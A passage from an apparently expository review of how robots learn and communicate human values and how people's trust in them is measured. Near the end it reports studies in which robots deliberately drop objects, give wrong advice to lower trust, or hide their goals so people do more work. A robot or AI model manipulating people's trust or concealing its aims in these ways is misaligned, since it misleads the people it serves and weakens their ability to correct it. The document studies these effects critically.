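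Suppose the coffee owner has watched and rejected 100 motions. The robot sorts its value model's predictions for these motions from lowest to highest. With α at 5%, the threshold is the 96th prediction. If the robot carries out only motions that score above it, at most 5% of the motions she would reject can get through. This holds even if the value model lacks a feature for her clothes or has the wrong β. A poor model produces a high threshold, so the robot turns down many motions she would have accepted. The 96 resembles the 99 in Trinh and colleagues' calculation, but their 100 values came from the robot's own beliefs rather than the owner's verdicts.

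The guarantee is an average over many cases, so nearly all the failures could involve one kind of motion. It also applies only to observable outcomes. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), which studies preference learning in general rather than robots, constructs sets that contain a person's hidden relative rewards with a guaranteed probability. It infers these rewards from the person's choices by assuming that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to longer rankings. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee for the hidden rewards no longer holds.

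Conformal prediction makes one assumption, that the new example is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. People who react to the robot can violate this assumption. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that pedestrians move differently when a robot changes its plan, so limits calculated from their earlier movements are no longer valid. Its method recalculates the limits for each new plan by simulating how people would respond, so it again depends on a model of how people behave.

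A robot can also break the assumption through its own search, even if no one reacts to it. If the 100 rejected motions came from ordinary attempts, and the robot then searches thousands of new motions for the one with the highest score, it will tend to find a motion that its value model overrates. The 5% limit doesn't apply to that motion, because it isn't typical of the rejected group. The owner would get a more useful threshold by judging the motions that the finished robot selects as its best, in a simulator or with an empty cup. That threshold would be valid for that robot on tables like those she tested, and she would have to repeat the test after any further training.

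## What does communication in both directions add?

In the methods described so far, the coffee owner mostly provides evidence and the robot draws conclusions from it. She could teach it faster if she knew what it had got wrong. If the robot thinks she doesn't care about the laptop, she should show it the detour, and if it thinks she doesn't mind spills, she should show it how to keep the cup upright. The robot can help by showing her what it believes, and by considering that she may have chosen her actions to teach it.

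### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), both players get the same reward at every step:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ (theta) is the human's values, such as her weights on time, tilt and the laptop. The human knows θ from the start. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ and has to infer the true one from what she does.

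CIRL is meant to fix two problems with ordinary IRL. A robot that adopted a person's reward function might try to get coffee for itself, whereas a robot in CIRL earns reward when the person gets her coffee. IRL also assumes that people do the task as efficiently as they can, as though no robot were there. But making a quick cup of coffee is a poor way to show a robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the heat. In CIRL, the human has a reason to teach, and the robot to ask questions, whenever doing so raises the shared reward, so the designer doesn't need to add rules for either.

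Computing the best strategies for two players who know different things is usually very hard. It is easier in CIRL because θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single imaginary coordinator could plan for both players, and that the robot's best strategy depends only on the current state and the robot's probabilities over θ. However, the coordinator must plan a human action for every possible θ, so its number of options grows exponentially with the number of possible θs. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor, which also let them model people who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

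### Giving up a little reward to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why a good teacher doesn't always do the task the best way. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples. A robot that expects this would learn only that θ is below 0.5. If it initially considered every value of θ equally likely, its best response is to act as if θ were 0.25, the average of the remaining values, and make 90 staples.

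| What she makes | Her reward | What the robot makes | Reward from the robot's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 by making one of each but gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. Two staples give a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each gives 51, so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5. She does better by teaching the robot even though it doesn't expect to be taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that they are just doing the task.

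They also tested this in a simulated grid world with 500 random reward functions. The robot used IRL to learn from one path generated by a program, then acted alone. An "expert" path earned as much reward as possible, while an "instructive" path gave up some reward to make its feature totals closer to those the robot would expect from someone with that reward function. In one example, the expert path went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The instructive path also visited a second good area. Across all 500 reward functions, instructive paths led to significantly lower regret (p < 0.0001).

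Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate rationality coefficient. A robot learns nothing from the human's path if it expects her to behave randomly. If it expects her to behave perfectly, it predicts the same path for many reward functions, so she can't show it which one is hers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of these results. The best pair of strategies requires both players to coordinate before the game starts, and nobody can program a person to follow her strategy.

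### When waiting means soup

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfectly rational human with one who follows the Boltzmann model. She is pedagogic, so she considers what the robot will learn from each action. The robot is pragmatic, so it expects her to do this and interprets her actions accordingly.

In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she probably wants salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toast, but only the salad needs spinach. She can't make the soup alone because only the robot can purée tomatoes. At one point, she waits instead of adding spinach.

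As an invented example, suppose the robot starts with an 80% probability that she wants salad and 20% that she wants soup, and she can only wait or add spinach. If she wants soup, she will wait, because spinach would ruin it. If she wants salad, her choice depends on what she thinks the robot knows. A literal robot assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so she might leave the spinach to it. Suppose it therefore expects her to wait half the time when she wants salad. When she waits, its probability of soup rises from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, so it carries on making salad.

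A pragmatic robot assumes that she knows it is unsure. Someone who wanted salad would have a good reason to add the spinach, since waiting could look like a request for soup. If someone who wanted salad would wait only one time in ten, the probability that she wants soup after she waits is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. The robot makes soup, though she did the same thing in both cases.

Fisac and colleagues give the probability of each human action as

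P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

where b_R is the robot's current belief about the recipe and Q is the total reward the two can expect after taking these actions. Q includes b_R, so the value of waiting depends partly on what the robot will learn from it. This makes the problem circular. How good it is to wait depends on how the robot interprets waiting, and how the robot should interpret waiting depends on how good it is. Fisac and colleagues look for a solution in which the two agree, working backwards from the end of the task.

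They then calculated how often the pair would cook the right meal out of four, when the robot initially considered all four equally likely:

| How reliably the human chooses | She ignores what the robot infers, and the robot uses ordinary IRL | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but no real people took part, and the robot's model of the human was exactly right. The two columns differ both in how the human behaves and in how the robot interprets her, so they don't show how much the robot's interpretation alone would help. The soup example is clearer because the human's actions are the same for both robots.

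The two players also need to share a convention. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the red object seems natural, but pressing red for the blue one works equally well if both players expect it. People often settle on the obvious convention, and a robot would need to do the same. Milli and Dragan showed that a pragmatic robot also makes mistakes when it assumes someone is teaching it but the person is only doing the task.

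### Three scouts and a commander

Yuan and colleagues tested two-way communication between real people and simulated robots in a browser game. The participant commands three robot scouts that have to find a safe path across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The four goals are saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting resources. The game gives each participant one of seven sets of weights on these goals, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts aren't given the weights and start with an estimate of 25% for each goal.

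In each round, every scout proposes a route and the participant accepts or rejects it. A scout whose route is rejected makes a new plan with the updated weights, without asking again, so the participant can't steer it step by step. The scouts always propose the routes that rank best under their current weights. A robot that chose questions by information gain would propose the routes it was most uncertain about, which Yuan and colleagues thought would make it seem unreliable. Proposing the best routes also shows the participant what those weights favor. For example, a participant whose mission is to investigate suspicious devices can see that something is wrong if all three routes avoid them.

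The scouts learn from the answers in two ways. They assume that a participant is more likely to accept a route if it serves the goals she values, so accepting it raises the weights on those goals. They also consider the other answers she could have given. With three routes to accept or reject, there are eight possible sets of answers. The scouts assume that she chooses each set m with a probability proportional to

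exp(−β ‖w + α g(m) − w*‖²)

where w is the scouts' current list of weights, w* is the true list, g(m) is the direction in which those answers would move the weights and α is the step size. A helpful participant will tend to choose the answers that bring the scouts closest to the truth. The scouts don't know w*, so they use their weights after the ordinary update as a stand-in. They then move the weights further in the direction that distinguishes her answers from the ones she didn't give. This is a quick version of pragmatic inference.

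### What the explanations changed

Yuan and colleagues randomly divided participants into three groups. The first saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw each route's main benefit, such as being among the best for saving time. The third saw all of this, plus each route's drawbacks and how the scouts' weights were changing. The results cover 135 students, 45 in each group. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

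| | Routes only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When participants' estimates of the scouts' weights settled | No improvement during the game | 75% of the way through | Halfway through |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts learned in the same way in every group, so the explanations must have helped by improving the participants' feedback. The advantage appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted until the end. The scouts were still far from perfect. Ignoring ties, an agreement of 0.5 means they ordered three out of four pairs of goals correctly, compared with two out of four by guessing.

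The experiment provides good evidence that explanations help, but it doesn't show whether pragmatic inference helps, because every group played with scouts that used it.

Full explanations gave participants a better understanding of the scouts' weights than brief ones did, but they added about ten minutes to the game and did not significantly improve what the scouts learned. Yuan and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy with the map and three sets of messages to use the extra detail. They also suggest that accepting and rejecting routes may be such a simple form of feedback that people can choose the best answers without fully understanding the scouts. If so, full explanations might help more when people can give richer feedback, such as pushing a robot's arm or stating a preference.

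Every few rounds, participants also answered questions about how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though the scouts learned the weights much less well in the group without explanations. Yuan and colleagues note that trust depends on a robot's social skills as well as its performance, and that a short game may not change how people see those skills. The scouts were also unlikely to make catastrophic mistakes and always reached their destination, so participants may have trusted them regardless of what they explained. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it because no group played with scouts that failed badly.

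A game like this can show that people give better feedback when they can see what a robot is trying to do. It is much weaker evidence about how they would behave around a physical robot that could hurt them. The participants had their weights on the screen throughout, so they never had to work out what they wanted. Yuan and colleagues left testing whether closer agreement on the weights improves the team's performance to future work. They also removed 13 of the 148 eligible participants because their agreement scores were unusually high or low, so results would probably vary more among ordinary users.

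### Working out what the robot believes

The scouts could tell people what they valued, but Fisac and colleagues assume that their cook knows what the robot believes without being told. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their model, the person estimates the robot's belief, possibly wrongly, and uses that estimate to choose actions.

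With the two hypotheses from the coffee example, a robot that minimises its expected penalty takes the detour only if it gives "protect the laptop" a probability above 0.4. At β = 1, a robot that starts at 0.35 needs one demonstration of the detour to change its path, while a robot that starts at 0.01 needs three. An owner who assumes the robot is at 0.35 when it is at 0.01 will therefore stop teaching too soon.

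The owner can improve her estimate of the robot's belief by watching what it does. Li and colleagues model this with a *particle filter*, a standard method for tracking something that can't be observed directly. It starts with 100 guesses ("particles") about the robot's belief. After each step, the filter updates every guess as the robot would update that belief. It then gives more weight to guesses that make the robot's latest action likely, and draws 100 new guesses in proportion to those weights. If the arm heads straight for the laptop, for example, guesses above 0.4 disappear and the owner learns that she needs to show it the detour.

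The algorithm drops the assumption only for the human's choices. The robot would also need to know her estimate to interpret her actions correctly. It doesn't know it, so it uses its own belief instead, which is the same as assuming that her estimate is already right. Li and colleagues justify this shortcut by arguing that her estimate and the robot's belief will eventually agree.

Even if they do, the robot may still not have learned her values. The owner might know perfectly well that the robot is undecided between "avoid the laptop" and "keep left" without doing anything to settle the question. Li and colleagues therefore add a further condition, that her actions must keep providing evidence for her true values θ* over every alternative θ:

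Σ log[ P(a_t | θ*) / P(a_t | θ) ] → ∞

Here a_t is her action at step t. In the coffee example, each detour adds about 2.1 to the sum when the alternative is that she doesn't care about the laptop. When the alternative is "keep left", a detour adds zero until someone moves the laptop.

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated kitchen and a grid world, where a program that followed the Boltzmann model stood in for the human. The algorithm identified the human's preferences better than three others, including one that allowed for human errors but ignored her estimate of the robot's belief. But the simulated human took the robot into account only when the algorithm assumed she would, so some of the new algorithm's advantage may have come from better teaching.

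The results also depended on how reliably she chose. In a separate kitchen test, Li and colleagues gave her a wrong initial estimate of the robot's belief. At β = 0.5, her choices were so random that neither her estimate nor the robot's belief ever settled. Her estimate became accurate after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10, but the robot ended up more confident of her true preference at β = 5 than at β = 10. Li and colleagues suggest that a highly rational person chooses fewer actions that teach the robot. But in Fisac and colleagues' calculations the perfectly rational human did best, so the advantage of β = 5 over β = 10 may be specific to Li and colleagues' set-up.

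The number of steps may be a bigger obstacle. Yuan and colleagues' participants gave feedback for about 16 rounds, and an owner seems unlikely to correct her robot 140 times before she knows what it has learned. It is also unclear whether people track a robot's beliefs in a similar way. A robot that states its current weights, as the scouts did, could spare the owner much of the work.

### How people adapt to the robot

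When an owner changes how she teaches after seeing what the robot believes, she and the robot are adapting to each other. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for alignment that includes both kinds of adaptation. The framework is based on a review of 411 papers published between January 2019 and January 2024, mostly about language models, so it is more useful for organising research on robots than as evidence about them.

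They call the two processes "aligning AI to humans" and "aligning humans to AI". The second involves helping people to understand AI, criticise it, work with it and adjust to its effects, rather than asking them to adopt an AI system's values. Each process covers two questions, which the table matches with examples from this section.

| Question in the framework | Example with a robot |
|---|---|
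| What values matter, and how do people express them? | Accepting or rejecting a scout's route |
| How can developers build those values into AI? | Updating the weights from the answers she gave and those she didn't |
| How do people learn to understand and criticise AI? | Estimating the scouts' weights from their explanations |
| How do people and society change their behaviour in response to AI? | Making one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot |

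Shen and colleagues found that researchers had paid little attention to implicit feedback, such as the options a person discards. A pragmatic robot relies on such feedback when it learns from the spinach that someone didn't add.

The framework is also much broader than CIRL. In CIRL, a person can change what she does and what she thinks the robot believes, but her values (θ) stay fixed by definition. Shen and colleagues argue that using AI can also change what people value. If so, an owner and her robot could come to agree because the robot changed her preferences, and a measure of agreement alone wouldn't distinguish this from the robot learning them.

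They also give a reason to be cautious about explanations, citing an earlier study in which explanations that AI developers and researchers considered effective did not help people find an AI system's errors. Yuan and colleagues' scouts had an advantage because they had only four weights, and a program generated the explanations directly from those weights. A robot whose value model is a large neural network has no such short list to report. If it told the coffee owner that it was avoiding the laptop when it had really learned to keep left, she would have no reason to correct it until she moved the laptop.

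## Does people's trust follow how well the robot has learned?

A robot that has learned "keep left" instead of "avoid the laptop" will deliver its owner's coffee safely every day until she moves the laptop. By then she may have stopped watching the arm. How closely she watches depends on her trust. John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when that person is uncertain and vulnerable. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses the same definition.

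Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the robot is. Someone who trusts the robot more than its reliability justifies *overtrusts* it, and may not step in when it goes wrong. Someone who trusts it less than that *undertrusts* it, and turns down useful help. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, saw undertrust when people cleared a table with a robot arm. The arm could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would break.

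Someone with calibrated trust may still rely on the robot for some things and not others, because the stakes differ. In Chen and colleagues' task, the team earns 3 points if the robot clears the glass and loses 9 if it drops it. If the person takes the glass instead, the team scores 0. Leaving the glass to a robot that succeeds with probability p therefore pays off only if

3p − 9(1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above 0.75. For a can of fish, worth 2 points or −4, p must be above 0.67. For a sealed water bottle, which nobody minds the robot dropping, any chance of success is enough. A person who thinks the robot succeeds 70% of the time should let it take the bottles and the can but not the glass.

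### Asking people and watching them

Trust is an attitude, so the simplest way to measure it is to ask people about it. Many studies use a questionnaire by Bonnie Muir. Chen and colleagues' version has four questions, including how much the person can count on the robot to do its job. Researchers also measure reliance, for example by counting how often people accept a robot's advice or take over from it.

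People's trust in a robot may not match how they act towards it. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, treat trust and behaviour as needing separate models. Someone might trust the arm quite a lot and still take the wine glass from it, because dropping the glass would have such serious consequences. Someone else might follow a robot they distrust because they have no better idea where to go.

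Repeatedly asking people how much they trust a robot interrupts the task. Other researchers have tried to infer trust from brain activity, skin response or eye movements, but Guo and Yang point out that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. Their own model needs only the robot's record of successes and failures, plus an occasional report of trust from the person.

### Trust as a running count

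Guo and Yang represent trust with a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, which here count good and bad experiences. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The table shows an invented example with w_s = 1 and w_f = 3.

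| What the owner has seen | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Five successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Then one failure | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Then eleven more successes | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |

One failure lowers trust by more than five successes can restore. The same failure lowers trust less in someone with more experience. After 50 successes, for example, trust would fall only from 0.96 to 0.91.

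If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

With the weights in the example, trust settles at 0.75 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and at 0.25 for one that succeeds half the time. In this model, trust rises with reliability but stays below it whenever failures weigh more than successes. If a trust of 0.75 means relying on the robot three times in four, this owner will always undertrust it somewhat.

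Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones and used the drones' alerts to look for threats. The alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's first ten reports and every tenth report after that. Its average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most participants, failures lowered trust more than successes raised it.

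The model didn't fit every participant. Four reported very low trust almost throughout, and others' trust kept fluctuating instead of settling. A robot's good record would do little to calibrate the trust of people like these.

The model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes, which doesn't fit a robot that is still learning what its owner wants. Suppose the robot in the example fails on five of its first ten deliveries, then learns her values perfectly. Her trust is 0.29 after the tenth delivery, and the robot then needs 146 flawless deliveries to raise it to 0.90. Real people might forgive early mistakes faster if they knew the robot was learning, but Guo and Yang leave robots whose ability improves for future research.

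A more serious problem is that the count includes only what the owner has seen. After 20 safe deliveries, her trust in the "keep left" robot would be 0.92, as high as her trust in a robot that had learned to avoid the laptop, because her experience has the same gap as the robot's training data.

### Planning around hidden trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can account for it when planning. Chen and colleagues' robot treats trust as a hidden part of the state, on a scale from 1 to 7. It keeps a probability for each level and updates the probabilities when it sees whether the person intervenes. Such a planning problem is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses the same approach for a robot whose human partner may take over when trust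 is low.

The planner needs a model of how the robot's performance changes trust and how trust changes what people do. Chen and colleagues estimated both from data on 222 people who watched online videos of the arm, decided whether to intervene and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell furthest when it had been high. But including trust only slightly improved predictions of whether people would intervene. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose from −156.4 to −153.4, and the model that included trust had more parameters.

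The resulting plan was to clear the three water bottles first, since few people would object to that, and the wine glass last. A second robot, which planned without considering trust, reached for the glass first because it was worth the most points. Chen and colleagues tested both robots with 201 people online and another 20 who worked with a physical arm. The robot that planned with trust earned significantly more points both times. People also interrupted it less often, by 31% for the glass online and by 71% with the physical arm.

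Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The first robot did better because it attempted the glass after people had seen it succeed. The arm never failed in these experiments, so any rise in people's trust made their trust more accurate, and every interruption was a mistake.

### Trust in a robot that learns your weights

Reliability so far has meant picking things up without dropping them or spotting threats correctly, but a robot can do both and still give advice that doesn't fit the values of the person it advises. In the building-search task that Bhat and colleagues study, a robot advises a person whether to send in an armoured robot first, which takes time but prevents injury. The advice counts as a success if it turned out at least as good as the alternative, judged by how the person weighs health against time. Each success or failure then updates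 trust as in Guo and Yang's model.

Bhat and colleagues' simulation shows why alignment mattered more when threats were common. A person who meets a threat unprotected loses 10 units of health, and sending the armoured robot takes 10 units of time. A robot that weights health and time equally will therefore never recommend the armoured robot unless a threat is certain. Suppose the person gives health a weight of 0.7 and time 0.3. At a site with a threat, their weighted loss is 7 without protection and 3 with it, so the advice to go in unprotected is right only at sites without a threat. If 30% of sites have threats, the robot is right 70% of the time despite having the wrong weights, but if 70% do, it is right only 30% of the time. A person who gave health a weight of 0.3 would find the same advice right at every site. In the simulation, a robot that learned the person's weights kept their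 trust in all of these cases.

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested learning with 54 students in a 3D computer game. Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, with a different adviser each time:

- one that assumed the student shared its own weights and never learned
- one that learned the student's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own weights
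- one that learned the student's weights and based its advice on them.

For 30 students, the learning started from a good estimate of typical weights, based on earlier participants. For the other 24, it started with every weight equally likely.

| Starting estimate | Adviser | Average trust | Advice followed, out of 40 | Intention to rely, out of 7 | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Doesn't learn | 0.73 | 36.0 | 4.34 | 61.5 |
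| Good | Learns, keeps its own weights | 0.71 | 35.3 | 4.10 | 60.3 |
| Good | Learns and adapts | 0.72 | 36.0 | 3.70 | 55.8 |
| Uninformed | Doesn't learn | 0.42 | 28.2 | 2.16 | 45.9 |
| Uninformed | Learns, keeps its own weights | 0.45 | 28.7 | 2.38 | 49.1 |
| Uninformed | Learns and adapts | 0.65 | 35.6 | 3.58 | 51.6 |

When the robot started without a good estimate, students trusted the adaptive adviser significantly more than the other two. They trusted a robot hardly any more when it learned their weights but didn't act on them. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023), an early report on 12 engineering students, found the same overall pattern. The researchers were still collecting data then, so those 12 may be among the 24.

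When the adviser started with a good estimate, adapting to each student made no significant difference to trust, agreement, workload or performance. The only significant difference was that students intended to rely less on the adaptive adviser than on the one that never learned (p = 0.012). Bhat and Shi suggest that small changes in the adaptive adviser's advice made it less predictable, but they did not test this. Average trust in the adviser that never learned was 0.73 with the good estimate and 0.42 without it. These figures come from separate groups of students, but the gap suggests that knowing what most people want can help as much as learning about one person.

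Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment, even though Bhat and Shi scored it by the weights each student had stated. Students saw a drone's estimate of the threat at each site, and Bhat and colleagues suggest that this was usually enough for students to decide well without advice. The adaptive adviser had learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. This made the task easier, with workload at 31.1 compared with 38.2 for the adviser that never learned. But students might have trusted the adaptive adviser because it agreed with them. To test whether trust comes from agreement or from good advice, researchers would need a task in which people often misjudge what serves their own values.

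The effect of risk is also less certain than the effect of learning. Bhat and colleagues varied the threat level only in simulation, and their 24 students all faced threats at 23 of the 40 sites. None of these studies showed with real people that misaligned weights matter less when a task is safe.

### Following a robot that has just failed

The students lost trust in advisers that gave them unsuitable advice, but in a 2016 experiment, people kept relying on a physical robot after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues first had a robot guide each participant through a building in an ordinary task. They then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it guide them badly minutes earlier.

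Even if one in five people in that position would refuse to follow, a group of 13 would contain no refusals about 5% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence that most people in this setting would follow, though it doesn't show that everyone would. A model that counts failures would predict that the half who had seen the robot perform badly would trust it less and therefore rely on it less.

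*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they weren't in real danger, thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment, or just been polite. They were also mostly young university students. Only a mistake by the robot during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow it. Even then, some did, in some cases towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

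The coffee robot's owner knows her home and has more time to think than someone in a smoke-filled corridor. But people may discount a failure that they think belongs to a different situation. If she blames yesterday's spill on a cluttered table, she may keep trusting the robot on a clear table, even though the real fault is that it learned the wrong weight for tilt.

### Showing the owner what the robot would do

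It would be better if she could correct her trust before anything spilled. One approach is to show her what the robot would do in critical states, where the best action scores far higher than the average one. Brown and colleagues tried these states as test questions.

However, the robot picks the states with its own value model. The slow detour is 5.7 points better than the average of the three original paths by the owner's weights, but the best path is only 1.7 points better than the average by the weights of the robot that gives the laptop only −1. That robot would rate the choice near the laptop as fairly unimportant and might never show it to her. The "keep left" robot would rate the choice as highly as she does and show her the slow detour, which would increase her trust in it. She would learn more if she chose some of the situations herself, including one with the laptop on the other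 side.

Another approach is to explain the learned reward. Chen and colleagues cite work by Ning Wang and co-authors in which automatically generated explanations improved trust and performance. Yuan and colleagues' explanations helped their scouts learn people's weights, but trust didn't differ between groups. Higher trust alone wouldn't show that an explanation works, because a persuasive account of a bad value model could also raise trust. A proper test would also check whether trust falls when a robot has learned the wrong weights.

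### Robots that try to be trusted

A robot that can predict how its actions will affect people's trust can also choose actions to change that trust. Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which the arm drops the wine glass 90% of the time and can also fail on purpose. They compared a plan that earned the team the most points with one that maximised trust.

The first plan began with the can of fish, to find out how much the person trusted the robot. If the person let the robot continue, it deliberately dropped the water bottles so that they would take the wine glass away from it later. The trust-maximising plan began with the glass. A person is most likely to intervene at the beginning, when trust is lowest, and then never sees the robot drop the glass, so the plan gained trust partly by hiding the robot's worst weakness. If they don't intervene and the robot fails, it loses less trust than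 it would later. This plan scored −1.65 on average, compared with −1.36 for the first plan.

Even the better plan misleads the person about the bottles, which the robot could have carried safely. Chen and colleagues had the robot fail deliberately partly because their arm couldn't speak. A robot that could speak might warn the person that it tends to drop glasses. They also acknowledge that a single number may be too crude to represent trust in a robot with different abilities. In the earlier example, carrying twenty bottles successfully would raise trust to 0.92, even though it isn't evidence that the robot can carry wine glasses.

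Guo and colleagues found that a robot can also have a reason to lower trust. They simulated a search task in which a robot advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. In one version, a person who distrusts the robot does the opposite of what it recommends. If trust is 0.2, the person does this 80% of the time, so the robot can get the right action that often by giving the wrong advice. Trust near 0.5 is the least useful because the person's response is close to random. Since failures lower trust faster than successes raise it, a robot with trust near 0.5 did best by giving bad advice to lower it. When the researchers assumed instead that distrustful people use their own judgement, the robot had no reason to lower trust.

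To prevent the manipulation, Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust:

R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k) · 1(trust rises)

R_m is the ordinary reward at site k, and the last factor is 1 if trust rises and 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, λ(k), falls from about 30 at the first site to almost nothing at the fifteenth. Trust rises, and the robot gets the bonus, only when its advice matches whether there was a threat.

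The table shows the results for an accurate robot that expects distrustful people to do the opposite of its advice. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | What distrustful people do | Reward, no bonus | Reward, with bonus | Final trust, no bonus | Final trust, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 | −801 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 | −833 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
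| 0.33 | Use their own judgement | −809 | −763 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The bonus barely reduced performance when trust started high. When trust started low, the bonus hurt performance if the robot was right about how people would react, and helped if the robot was wrong. A robot that correctly expected people to use their own judgement scored −711 without the bonus, so having the right model of people was more valuable than having the bonus.

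A bonus for advice that proves correct can still favour advice that is worse for the person. With the weights Guo and colleagues use, a person should wear the gear if the chance of a threat is above 47%. Advice to wear it is more likely than not to prove correct if that chance is above 50%, so the bonus and the person's interests favour different advice only between 47% and 50%. Someone who cared three times as much about injury should wear the gear if the chance is above about 15%. At 30%, the robot should tell this person to wear it, but it would be more likely to earn the bonus by telling them not to.

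Bhat, Lyons and colleagues instead model people who reject advice as choosing for themselves, usually picking the option that scores best under their own weights. They report that this removes the robot's incentive to manipulate trust, without the need for a bonus, as long as the robot's values match the person's. But a robot that is still learning those values can't yet meet that condition.

A robot can also manipulate people by exploiting their trust, without changing how much they trust it. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a trusting person assumes that the robot's actions are not meant to influence them. For example, a robot that can carry two plates brings only one, so that the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches the rest. In the paper's worked version of this example, the robot's reward rises from 2.4 to 2.8, while the person's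 falls from 4 to 2.

Losey and Sadigh also had ten people balance a simulated pendulum with a robot whose goals were to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person to do more of the work. One version of the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. Participants did more of the work with this version, but the pendulum stayed upright less of the time. On a seven-point scale, they rated how far this robot shared the goal of keeping the pendulum upright at 3.45, compared with 5.60 for a robot that simply helped. Yet they rated their understanding of the two robots' goals about the same, at 5.05 and 5.45 (p = 0.38). With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in that rating, but people were clearly misled about the robot's goals without feeling much less sure that they understood them.

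This could be useful in rehabilitation, where robots often help patients too much. But it is harmful when a person needs to know what the robot is trying to do in order to correct it. If the owner of the coffee robot concludes that it is clumsy when it is trying to make her carry the cup, teaching it about tilt won't help.

Designers could instead reward a robot for calibrated trust, by penalising any gap between the person's trust and the robot's reliability. This requires a figure for the robot's reliability. Chen and colleagues gave their simulated arm that figure, but a robot that learns values has to estimate it, for example from its posterior. The robot with no feature for its owner's clothes assigned a 99% probability to her not caring about the laptop. If she hesitated to let it carry the coffee, it would calculate that she trusted it too little and try to increase her trust.

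## What if values change or people disagree?

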